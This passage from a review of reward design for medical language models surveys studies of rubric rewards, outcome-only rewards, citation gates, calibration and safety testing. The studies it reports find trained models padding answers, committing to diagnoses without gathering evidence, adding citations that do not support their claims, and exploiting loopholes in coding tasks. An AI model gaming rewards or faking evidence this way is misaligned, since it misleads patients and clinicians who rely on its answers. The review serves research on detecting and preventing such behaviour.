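| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics helps explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer about kidney stones, but not every false or irrelevant statement someone might add. After training, the policy met 42.5 per cent of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6, while its score on the criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6 to 49.6.

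Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come from saying more. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoidance, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the other questions. The smaller drop fits this explanation, but the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench, and its questions differ in other ways too. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

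*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the idea more directly by adding one criterion to every rubric. The criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage didn't fall. This gain is almost as large as the one from grouping the original criteria. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score to 43.1, recovering 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost.

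Missing criteria and compensation therefore both seem to matter, and fixing both helps more than fixing either one alone. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness. The training grader also applied it crudely, mostly by penalizing added detail. But ProRubric doesn't test grouping alone, since its failure clauses add requirements that the original rubric lacked.

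Graders that judge without a rubric can still disagree about what counts as a good answer. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy in 65.7 per cent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 93.6 per cent. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 33.1 per cent of pairs, and Luna did so in 80.2 per cent. In science, the two graders disagreed almost completely about the weighted-sum policy, apparently because DeepSeek judged the policy's fuller answers to be worth the extra length.

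### Rewarding precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat rubric coverage as a measure of *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. They add a measure of *precision*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, called FORK, is the harmonic mean of the two, which in its simplest form is

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

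The harmonic mean of coverage and precision is low if either is low, so more coverage can't fully make up for poor precision. A rambling answer with coverage of 0.80 and precision of 0.30 scores 0.44, while a tighter one with coverage of 0.60 and precision of 0.80 scores 0.69.

The method decides which sentences are necessary by having a grader match them to the rubric. Each criterion is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences tell the patient to drink water, each gets a quarter of a credit. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold count as unnecessary.

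Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical questions and had GPT-5.4 grade the results. The table includes three other rewards they tried.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
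| Coverage, with more weight on what to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers 68 per cent of the time. On HealthBench, it preferred FORK's answers 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for the coverage-only reward. Rewarding only the grader's overall preference produced answers that were preferred nearly as often but covered less.

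The two modified coverage rewards are direct attempts to add what rubrics omit. The two general criteria required everything in an answer to be necessary and factually correct, but they barely helped. Under a weighted sum, a policy can ignore a new criterion, just as it can an old one, and earn the points from other criteria. The single criterion added in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may have worked better because it was worth a fifth to a half as much as the whole original checklist.

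FORK discourages padding that the rubric doesn't cover, but it can still let minor criteria outweigh a critical one, because it uses the rubric to determine what is necessary. In the invented example, every sentence in reply B addresses one of the nine extras. If those sentences are all correct and none repeats another, reply B's precision can be 1, and it would then score 0.90 to reply A's 0.63.

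Its high preference scores also come from a test close to its goal, since the instructions asked GPT-5.4 to rate conciseness and factual correctness. A second set of instructions gave similar results. Ryu and colleagues report coverage and overall preference, so we can't compare FORK directly with ProRubric on appropriateness.

### Reusable criteria and length penalties

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) aimed to make rubrics cheaper by grouping similar HealthBench criteria and condensing them into 29 general principles, such as not inventing laboratory results. For each question, a language model picks the relevant principles. The response gets +1 for each desirable principle it meets, −1 for each undesirable one it shows and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of these marks.

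Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on HealthBench's health-data tasks when only the relevant principles were applied to each question, compared with 0.051 when all 29 were applied to every question. A shorter, more relevant list also gives the model fewer chances to earn reward for easy extra advice. But the reward is still a sum in which every principle counts equally. If the ten criteria in the invented example had equal weight, reply A would score 0.40 and reply B 0.90, a wider gap than before.

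Models trained with Health-SCORE did about as well on HealthBench as models trained on the physicians' own criteria for each conversation. This comparison tests coverage, so it could miss a fall in appropriateness like the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Yang and colleagues found that their method didn't lengthen answers, but they warn that a model can still exploit the reward in short answers by using stock phrases or too many disclaimers. For future work, they suggest weighting each criterion by how serious it is.

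Some newer evaluations penalize long answers instead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark based on real chats between clinicians and language models, as an example. A length penalty reduces the reward for padding, but it applies equally to useful advice. In the invented rubric, each extra adds 0.09 to the score and the ambulance adds 0.18. If every point takes the same space, each extra still raises the score when the penalty is below 0.09 per point. When the penalty is between 0.09 and 0.18, only the ambulance raises the score, and telling the woman not to drive would lower it.

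### What clinicians have confirmed

Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but language models judged whether each answer met them. To check one of these judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its judgments with 60,896 physician labels from HealthBench. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It matched the physicians on emergency referrals (0.65 each) and was furthest behind on how detailed an answer should be (0.45 against 0.57). That gap matters because the answers have grown to four times their original length.

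This makes DeepSeek a reasonable substitute for a physician on many of the criteria, though physicians often disagree with each other. The labels cover answers that came with the benchmark, not the long answers the trained policies wrote. For *Health-SCORE*, two experts checked 500 of the decisions about which criteria belonged together and found 95 per cent of them correct. That check supports the grouping of the criteria but does not measure the quality of the trained models' advice.

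Language models also judged the comparisons between trained and untrained answers in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Ryu and colleagues. Their judgments were consistent across several models from different companies, which is good evidence that training on a weighted sum can make medical answers worse. But physicians have not confirmed the size of the effect, and estimates of the fall in appropriateness range from 8 to 28 points depending on the grader. Physicians could check this directly by reading answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and choosing the one they would want a patient to receive.

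## Correct clinical decisions reached without the evidence

For some clinical decisions, a program can compare the model's choice with an answer key, such as the right diagnosis or the treatment in the patient's record, instead of scoring the reply's content against a rubric. Padding the reply then doesn't raise the score, and a grader has little to misjudge. But the model can still make the right choice without gathering the evidence it needed.

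An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the final answer or action. A *process reward* also credits the steps taken to reach it, such as asking a useful question.

Suppose the woman with the tight chest is having a heart attack, and a model can request findings about her before deciding what to do. One copy of the model orders emergency treatment immediately. Another first checks her troponin (a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood), heart tracing, breathing and blood pressure, then orders the same treatment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) value correct emergency treatment at 0.95 and subtract 0.03 for each question.

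| What the model does | Value of the decision | Value minus question costs |
|---|---|---|
| Orders emergency treatment immediately | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Checks four findings, then orders it | 0.95 | 0.83 |

If the reward depends only on the decision, a lucky guess and a justified decision get the same reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If each question also lowers the reward, the guess scores higher because it takes fewer questions. A model that sent everyone with chest pain for emergency treatment would lose reward on patients with a strained muscle. The reward therefore discourages some guessing, but only to the extent that wrong guesses are common and heavily penalized in training.

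### Three tasks with a known best strategy

Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks to find out what models learn from such a reward. In the first, the model decides whether to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In the second, it investigates chest or abdominal pain. In the third, it chooses how strongly to treat a patient with a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding.

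Each case has a hidden level of risk and a fixed list of findings. The model sees only the complaint or request at first, and can then ask about one finding at a time. A simple program, rather than a language model playing the patient, looks up and reports whether the finding is present. The dialogue ends when the model chooses an action.

Because Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities and values, they could calculate the best strategy exactly. The strategy is to calculate at each step how much each question would improve the decision on average, and to stop when no question would improve it by more than the penalty for asking. For example, if an abnormal heart tracing would change the treatment and raise its value by 0.40, and there is a 20 per cent chance of finding one, the question is worth 0.08, which is more than the 0.03 penalty. If the chance is 5 per cent, the question is worth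 only 0.02, so the best strategy is to skip it.

In the pain task, the best strategy involves 3.9 questions on average. Its reward is 0.161 higher than that of the best single action chosen without asking anything, so a model has an incentive to investigate.

### Premature commitment

*Premature commitment* means making the final decision before gathering the findings that would justify it. Murphy and Saenz used GRPO to train MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 300 cases of the pain task and tested it on 60 new ones. The table compares the untrained model with models trained in two ways, with results for each way averaged over three runs. One way uses question credit, a process reward that the next part explains. The rewards shown are the decision's value minus penalties for questions, and they exclude question credit.

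| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases with a near-best attempt (%) | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38 | 1.8 |
| With question credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67 | 2.1 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk cases. In one such case, a patient with abdominal pain needed emergency treatment. In half its attempts, the model from one outcome-only run asked a single question and admitted the patient to hospital, earning a reward of 0.17. The best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which earned 0.83.

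This can raise a model's average reward. Admitting an emergency patient earns 0.20 before deductions for questions, 0.75 less than treating the emergency. If two patients in 60 are emergencies, admitting both instead of treating them lowers the average reward by 0.025. Asking every patient one question fewer raises it by 0.03. A model that made both changes would earn a slightly higher average reward, provided its other decisions didn't change.

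The test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the fall from 0.160 to 0.098 illustrates a danger but doesn't measure its size. The untrained model managed a near-best attempt on one of them, but one of the three outcome-only runs lost that ability. The evidence that training reduced questioning is stronger, because it comes from all 60 cases and the three runs gave similar results.

The same thing happened in the prescription task, where the model had already learned to ask careful questions through supervised fine-tuning. Outcome-only training cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the reward on seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032, below the 0.151 that MedGemma scored without fine-tuning. A model that already gathers evidence well can therefore stop doing so after outcome-only training, though this result comes from a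 single training run.

### Credit for useful questions

Murphy and Saenz's process reward adds credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's hidden risk. They measure uncertainty with *entropy*, which is zero when the risk is certain and highest when every level is equally likely. The training reward is

reward = value of the decision − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total fall in entropy,

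where λ sets how much the credit counts.

Suppose the patient's risk is either high or low, with equal probability. The entropy is 0.69. If an abnormal heart tracing raises the probability of high risk to 90 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.33, a drop of about 0.37. With λ at 0.2, asking for the tracing earns a credit of 0.07, more than the 0.03 penalty for asking. Asking for it again earns no credit and incurs another 0.03 penalty.

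In the pain task, this credit raised the share of moderate-risk cases with at least one near-best attempt from 38 to 67 per cent. There were 35 moderate-risk cases, which makes this the most informative comparison in the experiment. Each case got 12 attempts, and an attempt counts as near-best if its reward is within 0.03 of the best strategy's. Because one near-best attempt is enough for a case to count, the measure shows that the model can succeed but not that it usually does. It also doesn't prove that the model had enough evidence, since a lucky guess can earn a near-best reward.

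The credit didn't restore thorough questioning either. The model asked 2.1 questions per case, compared with 3.9 for the best strategy, and even fewer in the two high-risk cases. One reason may be that GRPO still gives every question in a dialogue the same advantage, whether or not the question was useful.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of a question's value. Suppose a patient seems to have a 5 per cent chance of being at high risk, and an unexpected test result raises that chance to 50 per cent. Entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so the question loses about 0.10 in credit unless later answers resolve the uncertainty, even though it may have been the most important question in the consultation. Conversely, a question can reduce uncertainty without affecting treatment. Murphy and Saenz suggest that future rewards could credit a question for its chance of changing the best action.

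### Needless questions

Giving too much credit for questions makes asking them rewarding in itself. Murphy and Saenz tested this in the clot-prevention task, where a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33. The second column shows the credit for such a question minus the penalty for asking it.

| λ | Net reward for a useful question | Questions per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
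| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The best strategy asks about three questions. With λ at 0.2, the model asked more than that because each informative question gave a net gain in reward, whether or not it could change the treatment. With λ at 0.1, it asked roughly the right number, but its average reward was still lower than without credit. A model can ask the right number of questions and still choose the wrong ones or use the answers poorly. The task also offered little to gain, since even the best strategy earned only 0.075 more reward than the best fixed treatment.

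The results for high-risk patients are misleading on their own. With λ at 0.03, the model decided after one question in 93 per cent of its attempts, yet its reward on patients with a high risk of clots was 0.825, the highest of any setting. Murphy and Saenz attribute such results to a tendency to treat aggressively with little information. This suits patients who are likely to have a clot, but it exposes others to needless bleeding.

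Murphy and Saenz also tried training the model to ask and to decide in separate phases. On the pain task, this produced near-best attempts on both high-risk cases partway through training, with 4.4 questions per case. By the end, the model asked 5.0 questions per case and had lost its advantage on one of the two. At the earlier point, the share of low-risk patients with a near-best attempt had already fallen from 48 to 4 per cent. They also chose that point by looking at the test cases, so the result looks better than it would on new patients.

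Reinforcement learning only partly repaired a known gap in one model's training examples. Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned the model on example dialogues after removing 70 per cent of the high-risk cases. It did well on average (a reward of 0.337) but badly on 14 high-risk test cases (−0.285), although it could produce a near-best attempt at each one. Reinforcement learning with question credit raised the high-risk reward to 0.092, but the model then produced near-best attempts on only 14 per cent of those cases. It had learned to avoid the worst decisions but not to investigate properly. Adding the missing examples before reinforcement learning may be a more reliable repair.

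The tasks are stylized, with yes-or-no findings and truthful answers, and no clinician has validated the values that Murphy and Saenz gave each decision. Most of the results beyond the main comparison come from single runs. The experiments are useful because the best strategy is known exactly, which would be impossible with real patients, but they can't show how often a clinical model would behave this way.

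### Correct answers with unsupported citations

A model can also skip the evidence when it searches documents instead of questioning a patient. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts. The model writes a summary of the evidence, with a numbered citation for each claim, and then gives its answer.

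In one example, a model correctly recommends a heart drug but cites a trial as showing that the drug cut events by 38 per cent, when the trial found 14 per cent. A doctor who trusts the citation will overestimate the benefit and may overlook an alternative.

Chen and colleagues first trained the model on example searches that they had filtered for correct answers and supported claims. They then trained one version with an outcome-only reward. Its accuracy rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of its claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. They call this share the fabrication rate, which is a slightly too strong name because true statements without a citation also count.

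A combined quality score did not reveal the problem. This score is the average of GPT-5.5's ratings of each response on five qualities, each rated from 0 to 5. The last column shows a version trained with an extra reward for supported claims.

| Quality | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only reward | Reward for supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
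| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Combined score | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

Outcome-only training raised the combined score by 0.23 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved by more than the other two qualities fell. A developer who chose a model by combined score would have picked the one with less factual support. Medical rubrics have the same compensation problem, but in the reward instead of the evaluation.

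Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models used the search results by replacing them with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 5 points for the outcome-only model and by 17 points for the model rewarded for supported claims. The outcome-only model was evidently answering mostly from memory and adding citations that made its answers look researched.

### A gate for correct answers

The improved version gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary passes a check. A separate language model estimates how likely it is that the cited text supports each claim. The reward is

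reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × share of search budget used.

If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and support is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and support is −0.5. In the examples below, all the searches are relevant and the model uses half its search budget.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, all claims supported (average 0.9) | 1.60 |
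| Wrong answer, all claims supported (average 0.9) | 0.60 |
| Correct answer, one unsupported claim | −0.10 |

The gate ranks a wrong answer with good citations above a correct answer with one bad citation. The ranking is defensible because a clinician can check a cited source and find the flaw in the argument, while a false citation makes a correct answer look better supported than it is. It would be harder to defend where nobody will read the sources.

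With this reward, the fabrication rate fell to 4.7 per cent and accuracy stayed at 75.1 per cent. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate but still rewarded support, the fabrication rate was 12.8 per cent, because a correct answer with a false citation earned credit again. The model's summaries also covered more of the evidence that physicians considered important, so it didn't just avoid false claims by writing less.

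The main measurements come from GPT-5.5, but physicians who checked its judgments agreed with them well (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't prove that the evidence influenced the answer. A model could decide from memory, then search for a source that agrees, and earn the same reward as if it had read first and decided afterwards. The exam questions also describe each patient fully, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would notice missing information.

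### Penalties for skipped reasoning

*Composite rewards* add several scores together. Chen and colleagues' gate also cancels the credit for accuracy after one failure. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) uses a simpler composite for medical multiple-choice questions. It is meant to stop models from stating an answer where their reasoning should be, or from writing their reasoning outside the section set aside for it.

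In one example, a patient has itchy, watery eyes. The model's entire reasoning is that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment. The choice is correct, but the model gives no reason for it.

The reward gives 1 point for a correct answer in the right format. It subtracts a penalty if the reasoning closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and another if the model writes too much before the reasoning section. The table compares each model with and without these penalties. A violation is behaviour that either penalty targets.

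| Model and test | Accuracy without / with penalties | Violations without / with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, similar questions | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.05 |
| Qwen, different questions | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.45 / 0.20 |
| Llama, similar questions | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.11 / 0.06 |
| Llama, different questions | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.32 / 0.36 |

The penalties worked well for Qwen, but Llama did worse on both measures when the questions came from a different collection. Both models were small, with 3 billion parameters. Tarek and Beheshti trained them on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from each collection, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

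The test for violations also uses the same kinds of checks as the reward. A low violation rate shows that the model avoided the stock phrases and followed the format, but a paragraph of irrelevant physiology would pass too. In a separate comparison, 15 people preferred the Llama model trained with penalties to the untrained one more than five times as often as the reverse. The preferred model had also had other training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

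### Matching doctors' infertility plans

Final answers can also come from real medical records. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 8,201 records from one hospital in Chengdu, China. An 8-billion-parameter medical model read each patient's history and test results, wrote out its reasoning, and proposed a diagnosis and treatment plan.

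Liu and colleagues first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, on examples that included both reasoning and a plan. They then continued training one copy with GRPO. The reward compared four fields of its plan with what the doctors had recorded:

reward = 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × ovarian stimulation regimen + 0.2 × infertility type + 0.2 × starting dose.

The first three fields score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The dose of the hormone that stimulates the ovaries scores 1 if it is within 25 units of the doctor's choice and 0.5 if it is within 50. A plan that matches the doctor's except for a dose 40 units higher therefore gets 0.9. The reasoning is not scored.

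Liu and colleagues compared four methods on 821 patients kept out of training. GRPO had the best average accuracy, with a small lead over the supervised model.

| Measure | Supervised model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct (%) | 92.57 | 92.57 |
| Treatment correct (%) | 73.81 | 76.49 |
| Stimulation regimen correct (%) | 63.70 | 62.36 |
| Average of these three (%) | 76.69 | 77.14 |
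| Average dose error (units) | 43.88 | 44.94 |

The gain in treatment accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the supervised model did slightly better on the regimen and the dose. GRPO's clearest improvement was in the written diagnosis, which the reward didn't include. The GRPO model's diagnosis fully matched the doctors' for 20.3 per cent of patients, compared with 16.1 per cent for the supervised model.

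Two fertility specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each response. For each case, they chose the best of three responses, one from each model and one based on the doctors' recorded plan. Across the 200 judgements, they chose the supervised model 51.2 per cent of the time, GRPO 26.2 per cent and the recorded plan 22.6 per cent, with ties divided between the options.

Liu and colleagues call this split between automatic scores and expert opinion an alignment paradox. They attribute it to GRPO not rewarding the model for preserving sound reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the figures of 51.2 and 26.2 per cent make it look. One specialist preferred the supervised model to GRPO 77.5 per cent of the time, while the other was almost evenly divided, at 54 to 46 per cent.

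The specialists also rated reasoning, diagnosis and feasibility on a five-point scale. They gave identical ratings only 41 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.05. Kappa understates their agreement because most ratings were 4 or 5, but measures that allow for this were still only 0.26 to 0.32. The supervised model's average ratings were 0.05 to 0.12 points higher, but no difference was significant after correction.

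One result favours GRPO. The specialists found irrelevant or false information (*hallucinations*) in 15 per cent of the GRPO model's reviewed responses, compared with 18.5 per cent of the supervised model's. Most hallucinations were harmless, such as an invented breast cyst, but 10 of the 67 across both models were potentially unsafe. Liu and colleagues consider both models' hallucination rates far too high for clinical use.

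The specialists may also have preferred a familiar style. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning examples that trained the supervised model and drafted the explanation attached to each recorded plan, so all three responses looked similar. Even so, we can't tell how much the specialists' choices reflected medical judgment and how much they reflected presentation. The low score for the recorded plans therefore isn't evidence that the models make better decisions than doctors.

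### Why a matching plan is not a patient outcome

The reward in the infertility study gives full marks for agreeing with a doctor at one hospital. It doesn't measure whether the patient became pregnant, gave birth or suffered a dangerous reaction to the hormones. If another regimen would have worked better, the model would still lose 0.3 points for proposing it.

Specialists often disagree about such plans. Liu and colleagues note that doctors elsewhere might reasonably choose differently because of local protocols, available drugs or their own approach to treatment. A model trained to match the records learns these local habits along with sound medical judgment, and the reward can't separate the two. Adding each patient's outcome would help only partly because, as in the sepsis study, the outcome would reflect only the treatment doctors gave.

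The specialists' ratings suggest that matching the record is different from making a good plan. On average, they rated the feasibility of the supervised model's plans at 4.23 when the dose exactly matched the record and 4.19 when it didn't. For GRPO, the averages were 4.07 and 4.10. Matches on the treatment and regimen made almost as little difference. These ratings don't measure patient outcomes either, but they show that the reward measured something the specialists hardly considered.

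Matching final fields can also favour common treatments over ones that depend on a particular finding. In standard IVF, sperm fertilize the egg in a dish. In ICSI, an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg, often because a semen test has found a problem. With GRPO, the model identified 91.7 per cent of the patients who had received standard IVF, up from 86.5, but only 54.2 per cent of those who had received standard ICSI, down from 63.5. The records kept semen results only in free text, and the model may have learned to choose IVF when it missed them, much as Murphy and Saenz's model admitted a patient without checking for an emergency. Liu and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only as a hypothesis.

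### Overconfidence

A doctor who knows that a model's diagnosis is uncertain can order another test. The model's stated confidence helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it reflects how likely the model is to be right. Rewards that depend only on whether the diagnosis is right don't encourage calibration. If a right diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time gets an average reward of 0.6, whether its stated confidence is 60 or 95 per cent.

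Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measured this problem in models trained on mathematics. They based a model's confidence on the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and calculated how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect answer to the same question. This measure, known as AUC, is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. During GRPO training, accuracy rose while AUC steadily fell.

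This happens because GRPO's advantage depends on the reward and not on confidence. A wrong answer gets the same negative advantage whether the model's confidence in it was high or low. Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO in effect optimizes for a wider average gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers, which doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.2 on each of two questions, and training changes these gaps to 3.0 and −0.5. The average gap rises from 0.2 to 1.25, but the model is now more confident in the wrong answer to the second question.

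Their method, CAPO, concentrates on pairs of answers that the model ranks wrongly. Each pair gets a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(gap / τ)),

where gap is the correct answer's confidence minus the incorrect one's, and τ controls how sharply the weight changes. If gap/τ is 2, the weight is 0.12. If it is −2, the weight is 0.88, so a badly ranked pair affects training about seven times as much as a well-ranked one. In tests on six mathematics benchmarks, CAPO improved calibration by up to 15 per cent over GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy was similar or better.

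CAPO is also meant to avoid reinforcing lucky guesses. It ignores correct answers to which the original model assigns a very low probability, on the assumption that their reasoning is probably faulty. That assumption could be a poor one in medicine, where the original model may also assign a low probability to correct reasoning about a rare disease. Wang and colleagues didn't test CAPO on medical questions.

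A good ranking is not enough for a patient or doctor who sees a percentage. A model that is 99 per cent confident in every correct diagnosis and 98 per cent confident in every wrong one has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident. Developers could instead ask the model to state the probability p that its answer is right, and subtract a penalty known as the Brier score:

reward = correct − (p − correct)²,

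where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if it states 60 per cent and 0.36 if it states 95 per cent, so honesty earns more. Wang and colleagues chose not to use stated confidence because it often depends on how the prompt asks for it.

Rewarding calibration would solve only part of the problem in the chest-pain case. A calibrated model might correctly give its first guess a 60 per cent chance of being right and still make that guess without requesting an ECG. Training would also need a separate reward for reducing uncertainty when more information could change the treatment.

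### Refusing harmful requests

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports evidence that models trained with rewards for checkable answers can improve at reasoning while refusing harmful requests at least as well as before. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless.

But a refusal test only checks whether the model declines requests it shouldn't fulfil, such as one for help making a poison. It doesn't check whether the model gathers enough evidence. The woman with the tight chest has made a reasonable request, and the model should help her. A model that passes the test could still decide too early what she needs and send her home after one question.

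General safety scores can also fail to reflect the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained their model with an outcome-only reward, its fabrication rate nearly doubled, but its safety score on a set of HealthBench consultations rose only from 50.5 to 51.3 out of 100.

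## Testing a trained model and making its safety case

Tests before release can show how a model behaves on the cases developers choose, and whether training improved that behaviour. Because nobody has used the model yet, developers still won't know whether students will remember a method next month or patients will recover. The tests are mainly useful for finding reasons to delay or limit a release.

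The experiments on tutors and medical models suggest a sequence of six steps.

| Step | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the target and the proxy reward | Gaps that are obvious on paper, such as a test taken today when the aim is recall next month | Errors in how the reward is calculated |
| List ways to raise the proxy alone | Shortcuts that people can foresee, such as giving away the answer | Shortcuts that nobody thought of |
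| Score checkpoints with graders and people not used in training | Behaviour that pleases only the training grader | Errors that all the graders share |
| Report rare and severe cases separately | Harm that an average hides | Failures too rare to occur in the test |
| Compare with the model before reinforcement learning | Damage done by the training | Faults that both models have |
| Set a stopping rule | Training that continues past its best point | A decline in something the rule doesn't measure |

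Clinical targets are hard to state because patients want more than a longer life. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) lists tolerable side effects, cost and quality of life as other considerations, and notes that the treatment with the best immediate result may not be the best in the long run.

To look for shortcuts before training, developers can edit sample replies and see how the reward changes, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did.

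### Testing a psychiatric interviewer

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) carried out several of these steps in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview psychiatric patients. During training, the patients were simulated and a language model graded the conversations against a clinical rubric.

In the main test, people replaced both the simulator and the grader. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, once with the trained model and once with the model before reinforcement learning. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. The psychiatrists judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3 per cent of interviews, and the earlier model's list appropriate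 in 33.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that the model had learned more than how to score well with its training grader. Both models had the same instructions and tools, so the training probably caused the difference. But the comparison doesn't show that the trained model is good enough to use. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7 per cent of the interviews. In a separate test on 127 simulated cases, it left out at least one critical question 60.6 per cent of the time.

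The interviews also became much longer, with a median of 60 turns for the trained model and 8 for the earlier one. Some of the extra questions were useful, since the largest gains were in taking the patient's history. But psychiatrists playing patients, like simulated users, may keep answering questions for longer than someone in distress would.

Schmidgall and colleagues reported severe failures separately, using 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

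| Failure | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating an acute risk as less urgent than it was | 30.5 | 12.9 |
| Missing a warning sign | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Recommending something unsafe for that patient | 6.2 | 0.8 |

Training reduced all three, but the model still underestimated the urgency in about one in eight of these conversations. Software that scans replies for dangerous text wouldn't catch many of these failures, because a model that never asks about a hidden crisis may write nothing dangerous. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary patients would encounter these failures.

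Average accuracy can also hide a change in severe errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions. When the researchers added one distracting sentence to the supporting evidence, average accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 92.5 per cent, but high-risk errors rose from 2.6 to 3.5 per cent, an increase of about a third.

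### When to stop training

A stopping point that worked in one training run may not work in the next. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming tasks and noted when at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. Models that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not necessarily reach that level sooner. Repeated runs with the same settings also reached it at different steps.

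Developers therefore need a stopping rule based on measurements from the current run. For example, they could stop training when an independent grader's score falls at two checkpoints in a row, or when any severe failure becomes more common than it was before training. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. They should also choose the checkpoint without looking at the final test cases.

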